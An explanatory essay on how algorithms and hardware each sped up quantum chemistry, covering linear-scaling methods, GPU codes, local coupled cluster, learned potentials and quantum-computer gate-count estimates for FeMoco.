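Exchange needs a different approach, which is to ignore it beyond a certain distance. This works in molecules that conduct electricity poorly, where exchange between distant regions fades quickly. Linear-scaling programs also replace the *N*³ diagonalisation with repeated multiplication of matrices that consist mostly of zeros, and drop entries that fall below a threshold. These steps also keep the error within a chosen tolerance, but they save little in metals, where the effects extend over much longer distances.

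Linear methods have large prefactors. In an invented example, a cubic method takes 2 × 10⁻⁹ × *N*³ seconds and a linear one takes 0.05 × *N* seconds.

| Basis functions | Cubic method | Linear method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 5,000 | 250 seconds | 250 seconds |
| 20,000 | 16,000 seconds | 1,000 seconds |

If faster hardware speeds up both methods equally, the crossover stays at 5,000 functions, but the hardware determines whether calculations can get that large. In 16 seconds, the old machine can handle 2,000 functions with the cubic method and only 320 with the linear one. In the same time, a machine 1,000 times as fast can handle 20,000 with the cubic method and 320,000 with the linear one. In a swap test with a 16-second limit, the linear method would do worse than the cubic one on the old machine and far better on the new one. As with the SAT solvers, better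 algorithms and better hardware reinforce each other.

Li and colleagues' tables show such a crossover between two programs for graphics processors. In the 6-31G(d) basis, GPU4PySCF took 31 seconds for ten iterations on their smallest RNA molecule, while GAMESS took 47. On a molecule with three times as many basis functions, GPU4PySCF took 318 seconds and GAMESS took 184. The scaling exponents were 2.1 for GPU4PySCF and 1.2 for GAMESS. The GAMESS times come from an earlier paper, so the exact crossover point is less certain than the difference in exponents.

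### The LSD molecule, 1975 and 2011

In *Computers 1967-2011*, a 2011 blog post, the chemist Henry Rzepa followed one calculation over 36 years. In 1975, a colleague in his research group calculated the shape of LSD. The molecule has 49 atoms, so the program had to adjust 141 quantities to find the lowest energy. It ran over a long weekend on a CDC 6600, a supercomputer that served a university of about 50,000 people. Rzepa guesses that it took around 72 hours.

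The 1975 calculation used MINDO/3, a method that replaces most integrals with simple formulas and fitted constants. In 2011 Rzepa repeated it with DFT in the 6-311G(d,p) basis, which he estimated to be 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than MINDO/3. The DFT calculation took about an hour on 32 processor cores. Multiplying the 1975 calculation's 72 hours by his estimate shows that the DFT calculation would have taken 0.7 to 7 million hours in 1975, so it ran roughly a million times faster in 2011.

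Rzepa noticed that Moore's law predicts about the same factor, but the numbers are too rough to conclude that software contributed nothing. Garniron and colleagues explain that Moore predicted that the number of transistors would double every two years, which people soon read as performance doubling every 18 months. Over 36 years, the first rate gives a factor of 262,000 and the second gives 17 million. By the residual method, software's contribution could therefore be anything from a 27-fold gain to a 23-fold loss.

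It is also unclear which programs Rzepa was comparing when he estimated how much slower DFT is. If he compared modern programs for both methods, the estimate already includes the improvements in DFT programs, and the factor of a million leaves them out. The two searches for LSD's shape also started from different structures, and the later search probably started from the worse one. His record shows how much more chemists could calculate in 2011 than in 1975, but it combines the effects of faster chips, more cores, better programs and a change of method.

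Rzepa's second example has the same problem. A calculation on a reaction involving 114 atoms took 8 to 10 days on four cores around 2003. By 2010, a more demanding version took 67 hours, and in 2011 he expected it to take about 10 hours on 64 cores. At least part of that last reduction comes from the extra cores, but he does not say how much the software had changed.

### Programs rebuilt for graphics processors

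In the early 2000s, chip makers stopped raising processor speeds because power consumption was growing too fast, and added more cores instead. According to Garniron and colleagues, chemists' programs then no longer became faster unless they were redesigned to do many calculations at once. GPUs have even more cores, with thousands of small ones that each have very little fast memory.

Li and colleagues show why moving an existing program to a GPU is not enough to make it faster. The central step of Rys quadrature performs about 0.19 operations per byte moved if the program fetches every intermediate result from the GPU's main memory. The A100 needs 6.1 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so such a program would run at about 3% of the chip's top speed. For the simpler integrals, they therefore wrote separate code that keeps nearly all intermediate results in the fastest memory.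 For the more complicated ones, the program adds each result to the Fock matrix immediately instead of first assembling the complete integral.

GPU4PySCF ran Hartree–Fock iterations 27 to 68 times faster on one A100 than PySCF did on 32 threads of an AMD processor. The hardware alone does not seem to explain a speed-up this large. Shinde and colleagues compare an Nvidia H100 with a high-end AMD processor from about the same time. The H100 has five times the peak speed in standard double-precision arithmetic and seven times the memory bandwidth. If the ratios are similar for the chips that Li and colleagues used, much of the speed-up had other causes, probably better code and the AMD processor running well below its capacity.

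A better algorithm on an ordinary processor can also match the speed of a GPU. *Fast and Scalable GPU-Accelerated Quantum Chemistry for Periodic Systems with Gaussian Orbitals* compares PySCF with TeraChem, a GPU program that did not yet use density fitting. For a block of silicon, each PySCF iteration on 32 threads was faster than a TeraChem iteration on an A100, not counting PySCF's long set-up.

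Another redesign places the electron density on grids of different fineness and calculates the repulsion with fast Fourier transforms, a standard technique for data on a regular grid. It also replaces the innermost electrons of each atom with an approximate potential. *Implementation of the multigrid Gaussian-Plane-Wave algorithm with GPU acceleration in PySCF* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method ran up to 25 times faster on an H100 than on 28 processor cores. Sun and colleagues time the method on clusters of water molecules. With the same program, an iteration ran 1.3 to 2.3 times faster on an H100 than on an A100, the previous generation, so this gain came from hardware alone.

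Some redesigns make sense only on particular chips. AI chips are designed to multiply low-precision numbers very fast, while chemists normally use double precision, about 16 decimal digits. Huang and colleagues, two of whom work at Nvidia, split each number into several 8-bit pieces. They use three pieces in early iterations, because the orbitals are still rough, and more in later ones. The program returns to double precision when the energy has almost settled. It reaches the same final energy as the standard code, with at most two extra iterations.

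On one workstation GPU, the RTX 6000 Ada, whole DFT calculations ran up to 364% faster than with the standard code, or 4.6 times as fast if the figure is taken literally. Both codes ran on the same chip, so the gain counts as software progress. But the new code performs several 8-bit multiplications for each double-precision one, so it is faster only where 8-bit arithmetic is much faster than double-precision. On an H100, which has fast double-precision units, it switches back to double-precision arithmetic earlier. *A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration* (2026) reports a smaller gain from the same idea, a 1.7-fold speed-up of the matrix inversion in a program for materials.

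The largest speed-ups combine changes in method and hardware. *Density-Functional Excited-State Gradients and Nonadiabatic Couplings on a Consumer GPU* (2026) reports a speed-up of 849 times on an inexpensive RTX 4060 and acknowledges that this figure reflects both. The GPU used a method related to density fitting, while the CPU calculated all the four-label integrals on a single thread. Using six threads would have made the CPU 4.8 to 6 times as fast, reducing the speed-up to between about 140 and 180 times. The paper calls its factors a conservative lower bound, but that seems hard to defend when the baseline uses one thread and no fitting.

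Shinde and colleagues warn that comparing GPUs with ordinary processors is misleading if it ignores power consumption and memory. They cite a study on the Summit supercomputer in which GPUs gave up to a sevenfold gain at equal power. They think even that figure overstates the GPUs' advantage, because the study compared them with Summit's host processors instead of a dedicated CPU machine. They also report that most older scientific programs make poor use of the newest supercomputers. Chemists could therefore still gain speed for some time by rewriting programs for existing hardware, even if chips stopped improving now.

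### No split like the one for chess

None of these papers estimates how much of quantum chemistry's overall progress came from hardware and how much from software, which the chess studies try to do for chess. *Novel Computer Architectures and Quantum Chemistry*, by Gordon, Barca and colleagues, recounts advances in both since the IBM mainframes, but its summary gives no such estimate. The timings above compare methods or chips within a few years of each other. Multiplying them would not give a total for the field, because the gains overlap and depend on the molecule.

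Grace's figures for physics simulations concern other problems. One chart shows software improvements contributing about as much as hardware to simulations of fusion energy. A second claim is that, between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped up simulations of simplified models of magnets about a thousandfold, and better algorithms added another factor of ten million. Both come from a 2004 report that argued for large-scale simulation, and Grace suspects that the examples were picked for their fast progress.

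A swap test for Hartree–Fock would be easier to judge than one for chess. An old program and a new one could each run a calculation on the same molecule in the same basis, and comparing the energies would check that both had done the same job. The choice of molecule would still matter a great deal, because a small one would show little benefit from screening or linear scaling, and a large one might not fit into the old computer's memory.

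## Faster chemistry that accepts a small error

Hartree–Fock calculations leave out electron correlation, the way each electron's position depends on where the others are at that moment. The correlation energy is the difference between the exact energy and the best energy Hartree–Fock can give. It is a small share of the total, but in a large molecule it can reach 10 atomic units, or about 6,300 kcal/mol. To predict reaction energies to within about 1 kcal/mol, known as chemical accuracy, a program must recover nearly all of the correlation energy unless its errors cancel.

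### Why a faster computer helps so little

Coupled-cluster theory starts from the Hartree–Fock arrangement, in which the electrons fill the lowest orbitals, and mixes in arrangements where some electrons have moved to empty ones. Physics Today's *A powerful quantum chemical method tackles a protein* (2013) explains that including every possible arrangement would give the exact answer for the chosen basis set, but the computation would grow exponentially. CCSD, for "singles and doubles", calculates coefficients only for moves of one or two electrons and builds larger moves out of these. CCSD(T), which chemists call the gold standard, adds an estimate for three electrons moving together. It usually gives relative energies to within 0.04 electronvolts, or 0.9 kcal/mol.

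With *o* occupied orbitals and *v* empty ones, the three-electron estimate takes about *o*³*v*⁴ operations. A molecule twice as large has twice as many of both, which multiplies the work by 2³ × 2⁴, or 128. Choosing a larger basis set for the same molecule, one that doubles only the empty orbitals, multiplies the work by 16.

The table uses the representative scaling exponents from *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (Gundlach, Sharkey and colleagues, 2025). MP2 is a simpler correction for correlation.

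| Method | Scaling exponent | Compute for a molecule twice as large | Size gained from a computer 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density functional theory | 3 | 8 times | 2.15 times |
| Hartree–Fock | 4 | 16 times | 1.78 times |
| MP2 | 5 | 32 times | 1.58 times |
| CCSD | 6 | 64 times | 1.47 times |
| CCSD(T) | 7 | 128 times | 1.39 times |

The last column is 10 raised to the power 1/exponent. If the largest molecule a computer can run CCSD(T) on has 20 atoms, a computer ten times as fast can handle 28 atoms, and one a thousand times as fast can handle 54. If computer speed doubles every two years, the largest feasible molecule doubles in size every 14 years.

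### Correlation is mostly local

Standard CCSD(T) spends most of its effort on electrons that hardly affect each other. The correlation between two distant electrons falls with the sixth power of their separation, so doubling the distance divides it by 64. Local methods save computation by leaving out most of these weak effects. The best-known one is DLPNO-CCSD(T), which Frank Neese's group in Germany developed for its program ORCA. The initials stand for "domain-based local pair natural orbital". It works in four steps:

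1. **Localise the orbitals.** Hartree–Fock orbitals usually spread over the whole molecule. The program mixes the occupied ones so that each covers a small region, such as a single bond. The Hartree–Fock energy stays the same.
2. **Discard weak pairs.** A quick estimate shows how much each pair of localised orbitals contributes to the correlation energy. The program leaves pairs below a threshold out of the full calculation.
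3. **Compress the empty orbitals.** For each remaining pair, the program combines nearby empty orbitals into a short list of pair natural orbitals, chosen to capture as much of that pair's correlation as possible. It drops those that contribute too little.
4. **Solve the equations.** The program runs the coupled-cluster calculation with these short lists, then adds the three-electron estimate using similar approximations.

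Suppose a molecule has 1,000 localised orbitals. They form 500,500 pairs, including each orbital paired with itself. If each orbital interacts noticeably with only 40 others, 21,000 pairs remain. In a molecule twice as large, the total number of pairs roughly quadruples, but the number with noticeable interactions only doubles. The short list for each pair stays about the same length, so the total work grows almost in proportion to the size of the molecule.

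The idea of pair natural orbitals was decades old when Neese's group adopted it in 2009. Their first version was much faster than standard coupled cluster, but calculating the orbitals took so long that its scaling was far from linear. By 2013 Christoph Riplinger had found a way to build the orbitals from functions centred on nearby atoms. Physics Today reports that discarding weak pairs reduced the complexity by up to 90%.

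### A protein in 30 days

In 2013 the group calculated the coupled-cluster energy of crambin, a small protein with 644 atoms. According to *Coupled cluster theory tackles a protein* (Miller, 2013), the calculation took 30 days, whereas a standard one would have taken many thousands of years. Miller does not name the machine, so the 30 days cannot be converted into a number of operations.

The estimate of "thousands of years" is an extrapolation, but a later timing suggests it is not exaggerated. *Performance of Localized-Orbital Coupled Cluster Approaches for the Conformational Energies* (2022) reports that standard CCSD(T) took 74.82 hours for dodecane, a 38-atom molecule with a chain of 12 carbons. Crambin has 17 times as many atoms. If computing time grows as the seventh power of the number of atoms, and the basis set is comparable, crambin would take about 400 million times as long, or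 over three million years.

The group used crambin to show that the calculation was possible, not to learn about the protein. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) reports a later, related DLPNO calculation on a 565-atom fragment of photosystem II, a protein complex that plants use in photosynthesis. The calculation took 70 hours on four processor cores.

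### Speed-ups where both methods can run

For dodecane, DLPNO-CCSD(T) with ORCA's NormalPNO thresholds took 0.83 hours and was 90 times as fast as the standard method. With the strictest setting, VeryTightPNO, it was only eight times as fast. This comparison covers a single molecule, and the speed-up should be greater for larger molecules because the standard method scales much worse.

Another local method, LNO, divides the calculation into fragments, each with its own small set of orbitals. In *Periodic Local Coupled-Cluster Theory for Insulators and Metals* (2024), LNO ran CCSD on diamond 200 times as fast as the standard method when each fragment had 381 orbitals. With 265, it was about 1,000 times as fast and slightly less accurate. Processors can also work on the fragments separately. For two stacked molecules of coronene, a flat hydrocarbon with seven rings, *Random phase approximation-based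 local natural orbital coupled cluster theory* (2026) lists a total of 943 hours for the CCSD step across 108 fragments, or about nine hours per fragment on 24 cores.

Local methods also make larger basis sets more practical. In *S66x8 Noncovalent Interactions Revisited* (2022), local calculations took three to four times as long when the number of basis functions about doubled. With the standard method's fourth-power growth, they would have taken about 19 times as long.

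In practice, the scaling is often worse than linear. *Scalable Ab Initio Electronic Structure Methods with Near Chemical Accuracy* (2024) found that the run time of DLPNO-CCSD(T) grew roughly as the cube of the number of basis functions. Run time also depends on the type of molecule and the settings. In *Benchmarking Nanoscale Noncovalent Complexes at the Two-Hundred-Atom Scale with Converged Local CCSD(T)*, Lao (2026) describes a calculation on a 90-atom complex that took three weeks on eight cores, with 3 terabytes of memory. It took 14 times as many core-hours as the 565-atom protein fragment because Lao used a larger basis set and stricter thresholds.

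Unlike these comparisons, one by ORCA's developers measures how much a chemistry program has improved over time. They recompiled a 25-year-old version and ran the same calculation on a 176-atom molecule with both it and the current version. Better algorithms made the calculation about 200 times as fast, while single-thread processor speed rose only about sevenfold over the same period. The developers tested their own program on just one molecule, and the comparison leaves out the gain from using more cores.

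### How large is the error?

On a test set of medium-sized organic molecules, DLPNO-CCSD(T) recovered more than 99.8% of the correlation energy from standard CCSD(T). For a correlation energy of 6,300 kcal/mol, an error of 0.2% is nearly 13 kcal/mol, far above chemical accuracy. The results are still useful because similar structures have similar errors, which largely cancel when chemists compare their energies. For different shapes of the same hydrocarbon chain, the journal version of the dodecane study reported average errors of only 0.13 to 0.14 kcal/mol, even with NormalPNO thresholds in one case.

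Errors cancel less well when large molecules bind weakly, because the binding comes from many small long-range effects that the thresholds may discard. Lao tested this on 14 complexes of up to 113 atoms, using a basis set small enough to run standard CCSD(T).

| Settings | Average error, kcal/mol | Largest error, kcal/mol |
|---|---|---|
| TightPNO | 1.05 | 2.44 |
| VeryTightPNO | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| TightPNO, extrapolated | 1.58 | 3.23 |
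| VeryTightPNO, extrapolated | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The extrapolation estimates what the energy would be if the program kept every pair natural orbital. It uses the results of two calculations, one with a threshold ten times stricter than the other, and adds half of the difference between them to the result from the stricter threshold. This increases the error with TightPNO. With VeryTightPNO, the extrapolation is accurate enough for Lao to use as a reference for complexes of up to 205 atoms, though nobody can check it against standard CCSD(T) at that size.

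Users therefore lose much of the speed-up if they need reliable binding energies. *The MOBH35 metal-organic barrier heights reconsidered* (2021) reports that a calculation on a metal-organic reaction product in the most demanding basis set took 3.8 hours with NormalPNO and 43.4 hours with VeryTightPNO, about 11 times as long. The ratio for dodecane was about the same.

In tests on stacked chains of carbon rings, Fishman, Martin and Boese (2026), in *Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems*, found that a looser DLPNO threshold sometimes came closer to the standard result than a stricter one. Tightening one threshold can raise the energy while tightening another lowers it, so errors may cancel at a loose setting. In *Sub-kJ/mol Precision at Practical Cost for Molecular Solids through Local Coupled-Cluster Approaches*, DLPNO with its tight setting came within 4% of the standard binding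 energies for pairs of molecules from crystals, even though it and another local method overestimated the three-electron part by 15% to 40%.

An accurate electronic energy may still give a poor prediction of a reaction. ORCA's developers found that DLPNO-CCSD(T) was often not much better than density functional theory for real reactions in solution, because errors in the estimated solvent and entropy effects could reach tens of kcal/mol.

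### Metals and strongly correlated electrons

Iron and other transition metals are harder because several arrangements of their electrons can have similar energies. Chemists often want to know which spin state, defined by the number of unpaired electrons, has the lowest energy. These states may differ by only a few kcal/mol, and the local approximation can affect each one differently. *Reconciling Local Coupled Cluster with Multireference Approaches for Transition Metal Spin-State Energetics* lists correlation energies, excluding the three-electron part, for one state of an iron complex. They change by 4.7 kcal/mol between the NormalPNO and TightPNO settings. Comparing this state with another is reliable only if the other state's energy changes by nearly the same amount.

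Stricter thresholds bring a local calculation closer to standard CCSD(T), but they cannot correct the errors of CCSD(T) itself. CCSD(T) assumes that one arrangement of the electrons dominates. In strongly correlated molecules, several arrangements have similar weight, and treating all but one as corrections may give a badly wrong energy. Ozone is a small molecule with this problem. CCSD(T) also breaks down as a material approaches metallic behaviour.

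A user cannot predict the size of the error from the molecule's composition alone. In *Utility-scale quantum computational chemistry*, Castaldo and Reiher (2026) describe coupled cluster as remarkably successful for weakly correlated molecules but note that the error of a particular calculation is unknown. Chemists usually estimate it from tests on similar molecules.

### The disagreement with quantum Monte Carlo

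Diffusion Monte Carlo is an independent way to calculate accurate energies. It moves many random samples of the electrons' positions and gradually favours those that represent the lowest-energy state. The exact wave function is positive in some regions and negative in others. To keep the calculation stable, the program fixes the nodes, which are the boundaries between these regions, using an approximate wave function, so errors in the nodes cause errors in the energy.

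*Interactions between Large Molecules* (2020) reported that Monte Carlo and local CCSD(T) calculations disagreed about several large complexes. For a C<sub>60</sub> molecule inside a carbon ring, Lao's recent local calculation gives a binding energy of 41.2 kcal/mol, while the Monte Carlo value is 31.1, with an uncertainty of 1.4. This gap of about 10 kcal/mol is too large for either method to serve as a benchmark until someone explains it.

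Three approximations could explain the gap: the local thresholds, the limited treatment of three and more electrons in CCSD(T), or the nodes assumed in Monte Carlo. Fishman and colleagues examined the first two for the coronene dimer. They estimated that standard CCSD(T) gives a binding energy of 20.7 kcal/mol. Local calculations gave 21.5 with very tight thresholds and 20.9 after extrapolation, so the local approximation cannot explain the Monte Carlo values of 17.5 to 18.1. Adding a fuller treatment of three- and four-electron moves reduced the estimate to 19.9. The full calculation was not feasible, so they inferred this correction from estimates for two stacked molecules of hexacene, a similar hydrocarbon with six rings in a row. The correction closes about a third of the gap, and they think the nodes probably account for most of the rest.

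Lambie, López Ríos and colleagues (2025) tested the nodes directly in *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo*. They chose two pairs of molecules, with 16 and 15 atoms, that were small enough for them to check every approximation. In the improved Monte Carlo calculation, each electron's orbital depends on the positions of the other electrons, which changes the nodes.

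| Binding energy, kcal/mol | Two acetic acid molecules | Water and a peptide |
|---|---|---|
| Best comparable coupled cluster | 19.52 | 8.20 |
| Monte Carlo, ordinary nodes | 20.13 ± 0.06 | 8.40 ± 0.08 |
| Monte Carlo, improved nodes | 19.65 ± 0.14 | 8.12 ± 0.16 |

With better nodes, the two methods agree within the uncertainty. But these pairs are hydrogen-bonded, and ordinary Monte Carlo overestimates the binding in such pairs, whereas it seems to underestimate it in stacked carbon rings. Lao cites similar evidence for stacked molecules and concludes that the nodes are the main source of the disagreement there too. Improving the nodes for a single small complex takes millions of core-hours, so no one has settled the matter for the largest complexes. *Brueckner Orbitals in Local Pair Natural Orbital Coupled-Cluster Theory* (2026) still calls it an "ongoing controversy". The evidence in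 2026 favours coupled cluster, though CCSD(T) probably overestimates the binding of stacked carbon rings slightly.

### Learning the answer from examples

A learned interatomic potential uses a neural network to replace the calculation that local methods only simplify. The network takes the positions and types of the atoms and predicts the energy and the forces on the nuclei, without calculating any orbitals. Like NNUE in Stockfish, it saves compute each time it runs because a slower calculation has already produced the training examples.

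OMol25, released in May 2025 by Meta and its academic partners, was then the largest collection of such examples for molecules. It contains more than 100 million density functional calculations on structures of up to about 350 atoms, covering 83 elements. The calculations took about 6 billion core-hours, an average of 60 each. A million processor cores would need 250 days to do them all. The partners say that potentials trained on such data are about 10,000 times as fast as density functional theory.

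These networks learn to reproduce density functional results, so even a perfect one would have the functional's errors. The OMol25 data were calculated with the functional ωB97M-V. Lao found that a close relative, ωB97M-D4, was among the best of the faster methods for large complexes, so the training data should be fairly good. Networks trained on OMol25 came close to the ωB97M-V results for different shapes of the same molecule, but did worse when a molecule lost an electron or changed its spin state, or when two molecules were far apart. Many such networks pass information only between atoms within a few ångströms of each other, so they miss some long-range forces.

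Performance also tends to drop outside the range of the training examples. Lao warns that potentials trained on small molecules may carry their errors over to large complexes or even amplify those errors. He left out one well-known family, ANI, because it had done poorly on large complexes in earlier tests. A learned correction inside a physical method did better. When Lao replaced only one such method's term for dispersion, the weak attraction between fluctuating charges, with a learned one, the typical error for 27 large complexes fell from 21.4 to 7.1 kcal/mol. Adding a learned dispersion term to MP2 produced one of the four methods he recommends.

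Microsoft's Skala, a density functional first released in 2025, also keeps most of the physical calculation but replaces the hand-designed formula for exchange and correlation with a neural network. Its training data included roughly 80,000 energies of small molecules, calculated to about the accuracy of CCSD(T), so it can be more accurate than ordinary density functional theory. Microsoft reported an error of about 1 kcal/mol for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms. For other reactions of main-group elements, Skala was about as accurate as the best functionals that include Hartree–Fock exchange, while its computing time was closer to that of simpler functionals. These results are little evidence of how accurate it is for transition metals or strongly correlated molecules.

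### When does training pay for itself?

A learned method saves compute overall only if people use it often enough:

uses needed = training compute / (running compute of the old method − running compute of the new one)

Generating the OMol25 training data took at least 6 billion core-hours. If a network replaces calculations that take 60 core-hours each, and running it takes negligible compute, it saves that much compute after 100 million uses. This equals the number of training examples, because each use saves as much compute as one example took to generate. A network only ten times as fast as density functional theory would need 111 million uses. These counts leave out the compute for training the network itself, which would raise them.

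A single simulation of moving atoms can reach a hundred million uses, because it needs new forces at every step and a step usually covers about one femtosecond. Simulating 100 nanoseconds therefore takes 100 million steps. For molecules twice as large as the average training example, each density functional calculation takes about eight times as long, so the break-even point falls to 12.5 million uses.

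However, few chemists would run 100 million density functional calculations. If they would otherwise have used a method that takes one core-hour, the network must be used 6 billion times to save as much computing time as its training data took to produce. It may also give them better answers than that method.

Skala's training data imply a much lower number. For molecules of the size it was trained on, Skala would have to replace about 80,000 CCSD(T) calculations to save as much compute as those data took to produce, ignoring the compute needed to run it. For molecules twice as large, each CCSD(T) calculation takes 128 times as much compute, so 625 uses would be enough. But if a local method 90 times as fast as standard CCSD(T) were available for these larger molecules, the number would rise to about 56,000. All three figures assume that Skala is accurate enough to replace CCSD(T), and its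 results for small molecules don't guarantee that for larger ones.

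## Chemistry algorithms for quantum computers

Researchers were making chemistry programs for quantum computers more efficient long before any machine could run them on a useful molecule. They measure progress with estimates that combine a count of the operations a program would need with assumptions about a future machine's speed and reliability. The operation counts fell without better hardware, but nobody has confirmed the reductions by running the programs.

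A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and *N* qubits can hold a weighted combination of all 2<sup>*N*</sup> patterns of zeros and ones. This suits chemistry, because the exact state of a molecule's electrons is also a weighted combination of many arrangements. Each qubit can record whether an electron occupies one spin-orbital, an orbital with room for a single electron of a given spin. A molecule with 100 spin-orbitals therefore needs 100 qubits, while an ordinary computer might have to store 2<sup>100</sup> numbers.

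### Ten billion gates for water

In *Gate count estimates for performing quantum chemistry on small quantum computers*, Wecker, Bauer and colleagues (2013) estimated how many quantum gates such a calculation would need. They used quantum phase estimation. A state with a definite energy has a phase, a kind of angle, that turns at a rate proportional to the energy. The program lets the state evolve, measures how far the phase has turned and calculates the energy from it. To halve the error in the energy, the program must let the state evolve for twice as long.

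The computer has to build this evolution out of gates, which are operations on one or two qubits. The program divides the time into short steps and, in each step, applies every interaction between the electrons one after another. For water in a very small basis set, with 14 spin-orbitals, one step took 20,494 gates. Reducing the error to about 0.6 kcal/mol required 600,000 steps, or roughly 10 billion gates in total.

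The number of gates grew as the ninth power of the number of spin-orbitals. Extrapolating from water gave about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> gates for a molecule with 100 spin-orbitals, which would take 19,000 years at a million gates a second, and still 19 years if gates were a thousand times faster. A molecule of that size was a sensible target because ordinary computers at the time could solve molecules with about 50 spin-orbitals exactly. It required only about ten times as many qubits as existing quantum computers had, but those machines could run just a few hundred gates before errors overwhelmed the calculation. Wecker and colleagues concluded that "drastic algorithmic improvements will be needed".

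### Logical qubits and Toffoli gates

Most recent estimates assume that physical qubits make an error in about one operation in a thousand. A program with billions of gates therefore needs error correction, which combines many physical qubits into one more reliable logical qubit. The surface code, the most common scheme, uses 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits for each logical one, where a larger distance *d* makes errors rarer. At *d* = 27, each logical qubit takes 1,457 physical qubits. In *A Denser Planar Surface Code*, Low, Huggins and colleagues (2026) calculate that just storing 108 logical qubits at this distance takes at least 169,000 physical qubits, including the space between them.

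Error correction makes T gates and Toffoli gates require many more resources than other gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. Each T or Toffoli gate uses up a specially prepared state, and the machine needs extra qubits to produce these states. Recent estimates therefore count only these two types of gate. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) counts one Toffoli gate as four T gates, which is a good approximation for these programs.

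In a common model, each Toffoli gate takes 25 cycles of error correction. With cycles of one microsecond, a billion Toffoli gates take about seven hours.

### Estimates for FeMoco

Researchers have tested most of their ideas on FeMoco, the iron-molybdenum site of nitrogenase, the enzyme that turns nitrogen into ammonia. FeMoco's core contains seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulphur and one carbon. It is hard to simulate because its many unpaired electrons have many possible arrangements with nearly the same energy.

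FeMoco has two standard models, and estimates for one are not comparable with estimates for the other. Reiher and colleagues introduced the smaller model in 2017, with 54 orbitals and 54 electrons. The larger one, from 2019, has 76 orbitals and 113 electrons. Storing the electrons' state takes two logical qubits per orbital, one for each spin-orbital, so the smaller model needs 108 and the larger 152.

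For the smaller model, *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) lists how many gates and logical qubits were needed in 2017 and 2025. The 2025 algorithm comes from *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (2025), an earlier paper by Low's group. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) restates its physical qubit counts and run times. Two other groups assumed different hardware. Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) assumed a trapped-ion machine in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*. Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) assumed cat qubits, which their company, Alice & Bob, develops, in *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*.

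| Estimate | Orbitals | Costly gates | Logical qubits | Physical qubits | Run time | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reiher and colleagues, 2017 | 54 | 10<sup>15</sup> T | 111 | – | – | – |
| Low and colleagues, 2025 | 54 | 3.4 × 10<sup>8</sup> Toffoli | 1,137 | 3.2 million | 2.7 hours | 0.1% errors |
| Low and colleagues, 2026, smallest | 54 | – | – | 89,000 | Under a month | 0.1% errors |
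| Low and colleagues, 2026, faster | 54 | – | – | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours | 0.1% errors |
| Kroell and colleagues | 54 | 2.0 × 10<sup>9</sup> Toffoli | – | 6,808 | 23.6 hours | Cat qubits, 0.05% errors of one kind, almost none of the other |
| Low and colleagues, 2025 | 76 | 1.0 × 10<sup>9</sup> Toffoli | 1,459 | 4.5 million | 8.6 hours | 0.1% errors |
| Low and colleagues, 2026, smallest | 76 | – | – | 167,000 | Under a month | 0.1% errors |
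| Kroell and colleagues | 76 | 6.9 × 10<sup>9</sup> Toffoli | – | 7,462 | 3.3 days | Cat qubits, as above |
| Koh and colleagues | 76 | – | – | 6.1 or 15.7 million | 1.4 days | Trapped ions, cycles 100 times slower |

The 10<sup>15</sup> T gates of 2017 are equivalent to about 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> Toffoli gates, so the count for the smaller model fell by a factor of about 700,000 by 2025. At 25 microseconds per Toffoli gate, the older program would run for 200 years. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* labels the 2025 count as T gates too, but the run time of 2.7 hours fits Toffoli gates much better. The newer program needs ten times as many logical qubits, so part of the reduction in gates came from using more memory.

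### How the gate count fell

The smaller model has 1.1 million different interactions between pairs of electrons, and the 2017 algorithm had to work through them in every short time step. Later programs factorise the table of these interactions, writing it as a sum of products of much smaller tables. Density fitting does something similar on ordinary computers.

As Kroell and colleagues recount, Berry and colleagues (2019) combined a simple factorisation with a new way to encode the energy, called qubitization. Von Burg and colleagues (2020) used double factorisation, which also breaks down each piece of the first factorisation. Lee and colleagues (2021) used tensor hypercontraction, which separates all four orbital labels:

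(*pq*|*rs*) ≈ Σ<sub>*μ*,*ν*</sub> *χ*<sub>*pμ*</sub> *χ*<sub>*qμ*</sub> *ζ*<sub>*μν*</sub> *χ*<sub>*rν*</sub> *χ*<sub>*sν*</sub>

The program now needs only the two small tables *χ* and *ζ*. The 2025 algorithm combines this form with double factorisation and uses about 22,000 numbers to describe the interactions in the smaller model, a fiftieth of the original count. This reduces the number of gates because most of the program's running time goes to looking up and applying these numbers.

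Qubitization replaces the short time steps with an operation whose angles encode the energies directly, so the program no longer needs tiny steps to keep the time-step error small. The number of times it must repeat this operation is

repetitions = *πΛ* / (2*σ*)

where *σ* is the permitted error and *Λ* measures the combined size of all the terms in the energy formula. A good factorisation reduces both *Λ* and the number of gates per repetition. Programmers can reduce *Λ* further with symmetry shifts, which change the formula in ways that make no difference for the correct number of electrons.

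Spectrum amplification, the main new idea of 2025, makes the angles more sensitive near the lowest energy. It rewrites the energy formula as a sum of squares plus a constant that lies a little below the lowest energy. If the gap between this constant and the lowest energy is *E*, the program can replace *Λ* with √(*E*(2*Λ* − *E*)). For the smaller model, *Λ* is 58.3 atomic units and *E* is 4.05, so the replacement is 21.4. With a permitted error of 0.001 atomic units, or 0.6 kcal/mol, the number of repetitions falls from about 92,000 to 34,000 for the smaller model and from about 282,000 to 69,000 for the larger one.

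Dividing the 2025 gate count by 34,000 gives about 10,000 Toffoli gates per repetition. Wecker and colleagues needed twice as many gates for one time step of water, which has about an eighth as many spin-orbitals, but they counted every gate, not only resource-intensive ones such as Toffoli gates.

In their study of quantum advantage, Gundlach and colleagues describe the same progress in terms of scaling exponents. The number of T gates needed for early versions of phase estimation grew as the tenth power of the number of basis functions, and later versions reduced this to the fifth power. Qubitization usually reduced it to about the third. For long chains of hydrogen atoms, Lee and colleagues reached an exponent of 2.1.

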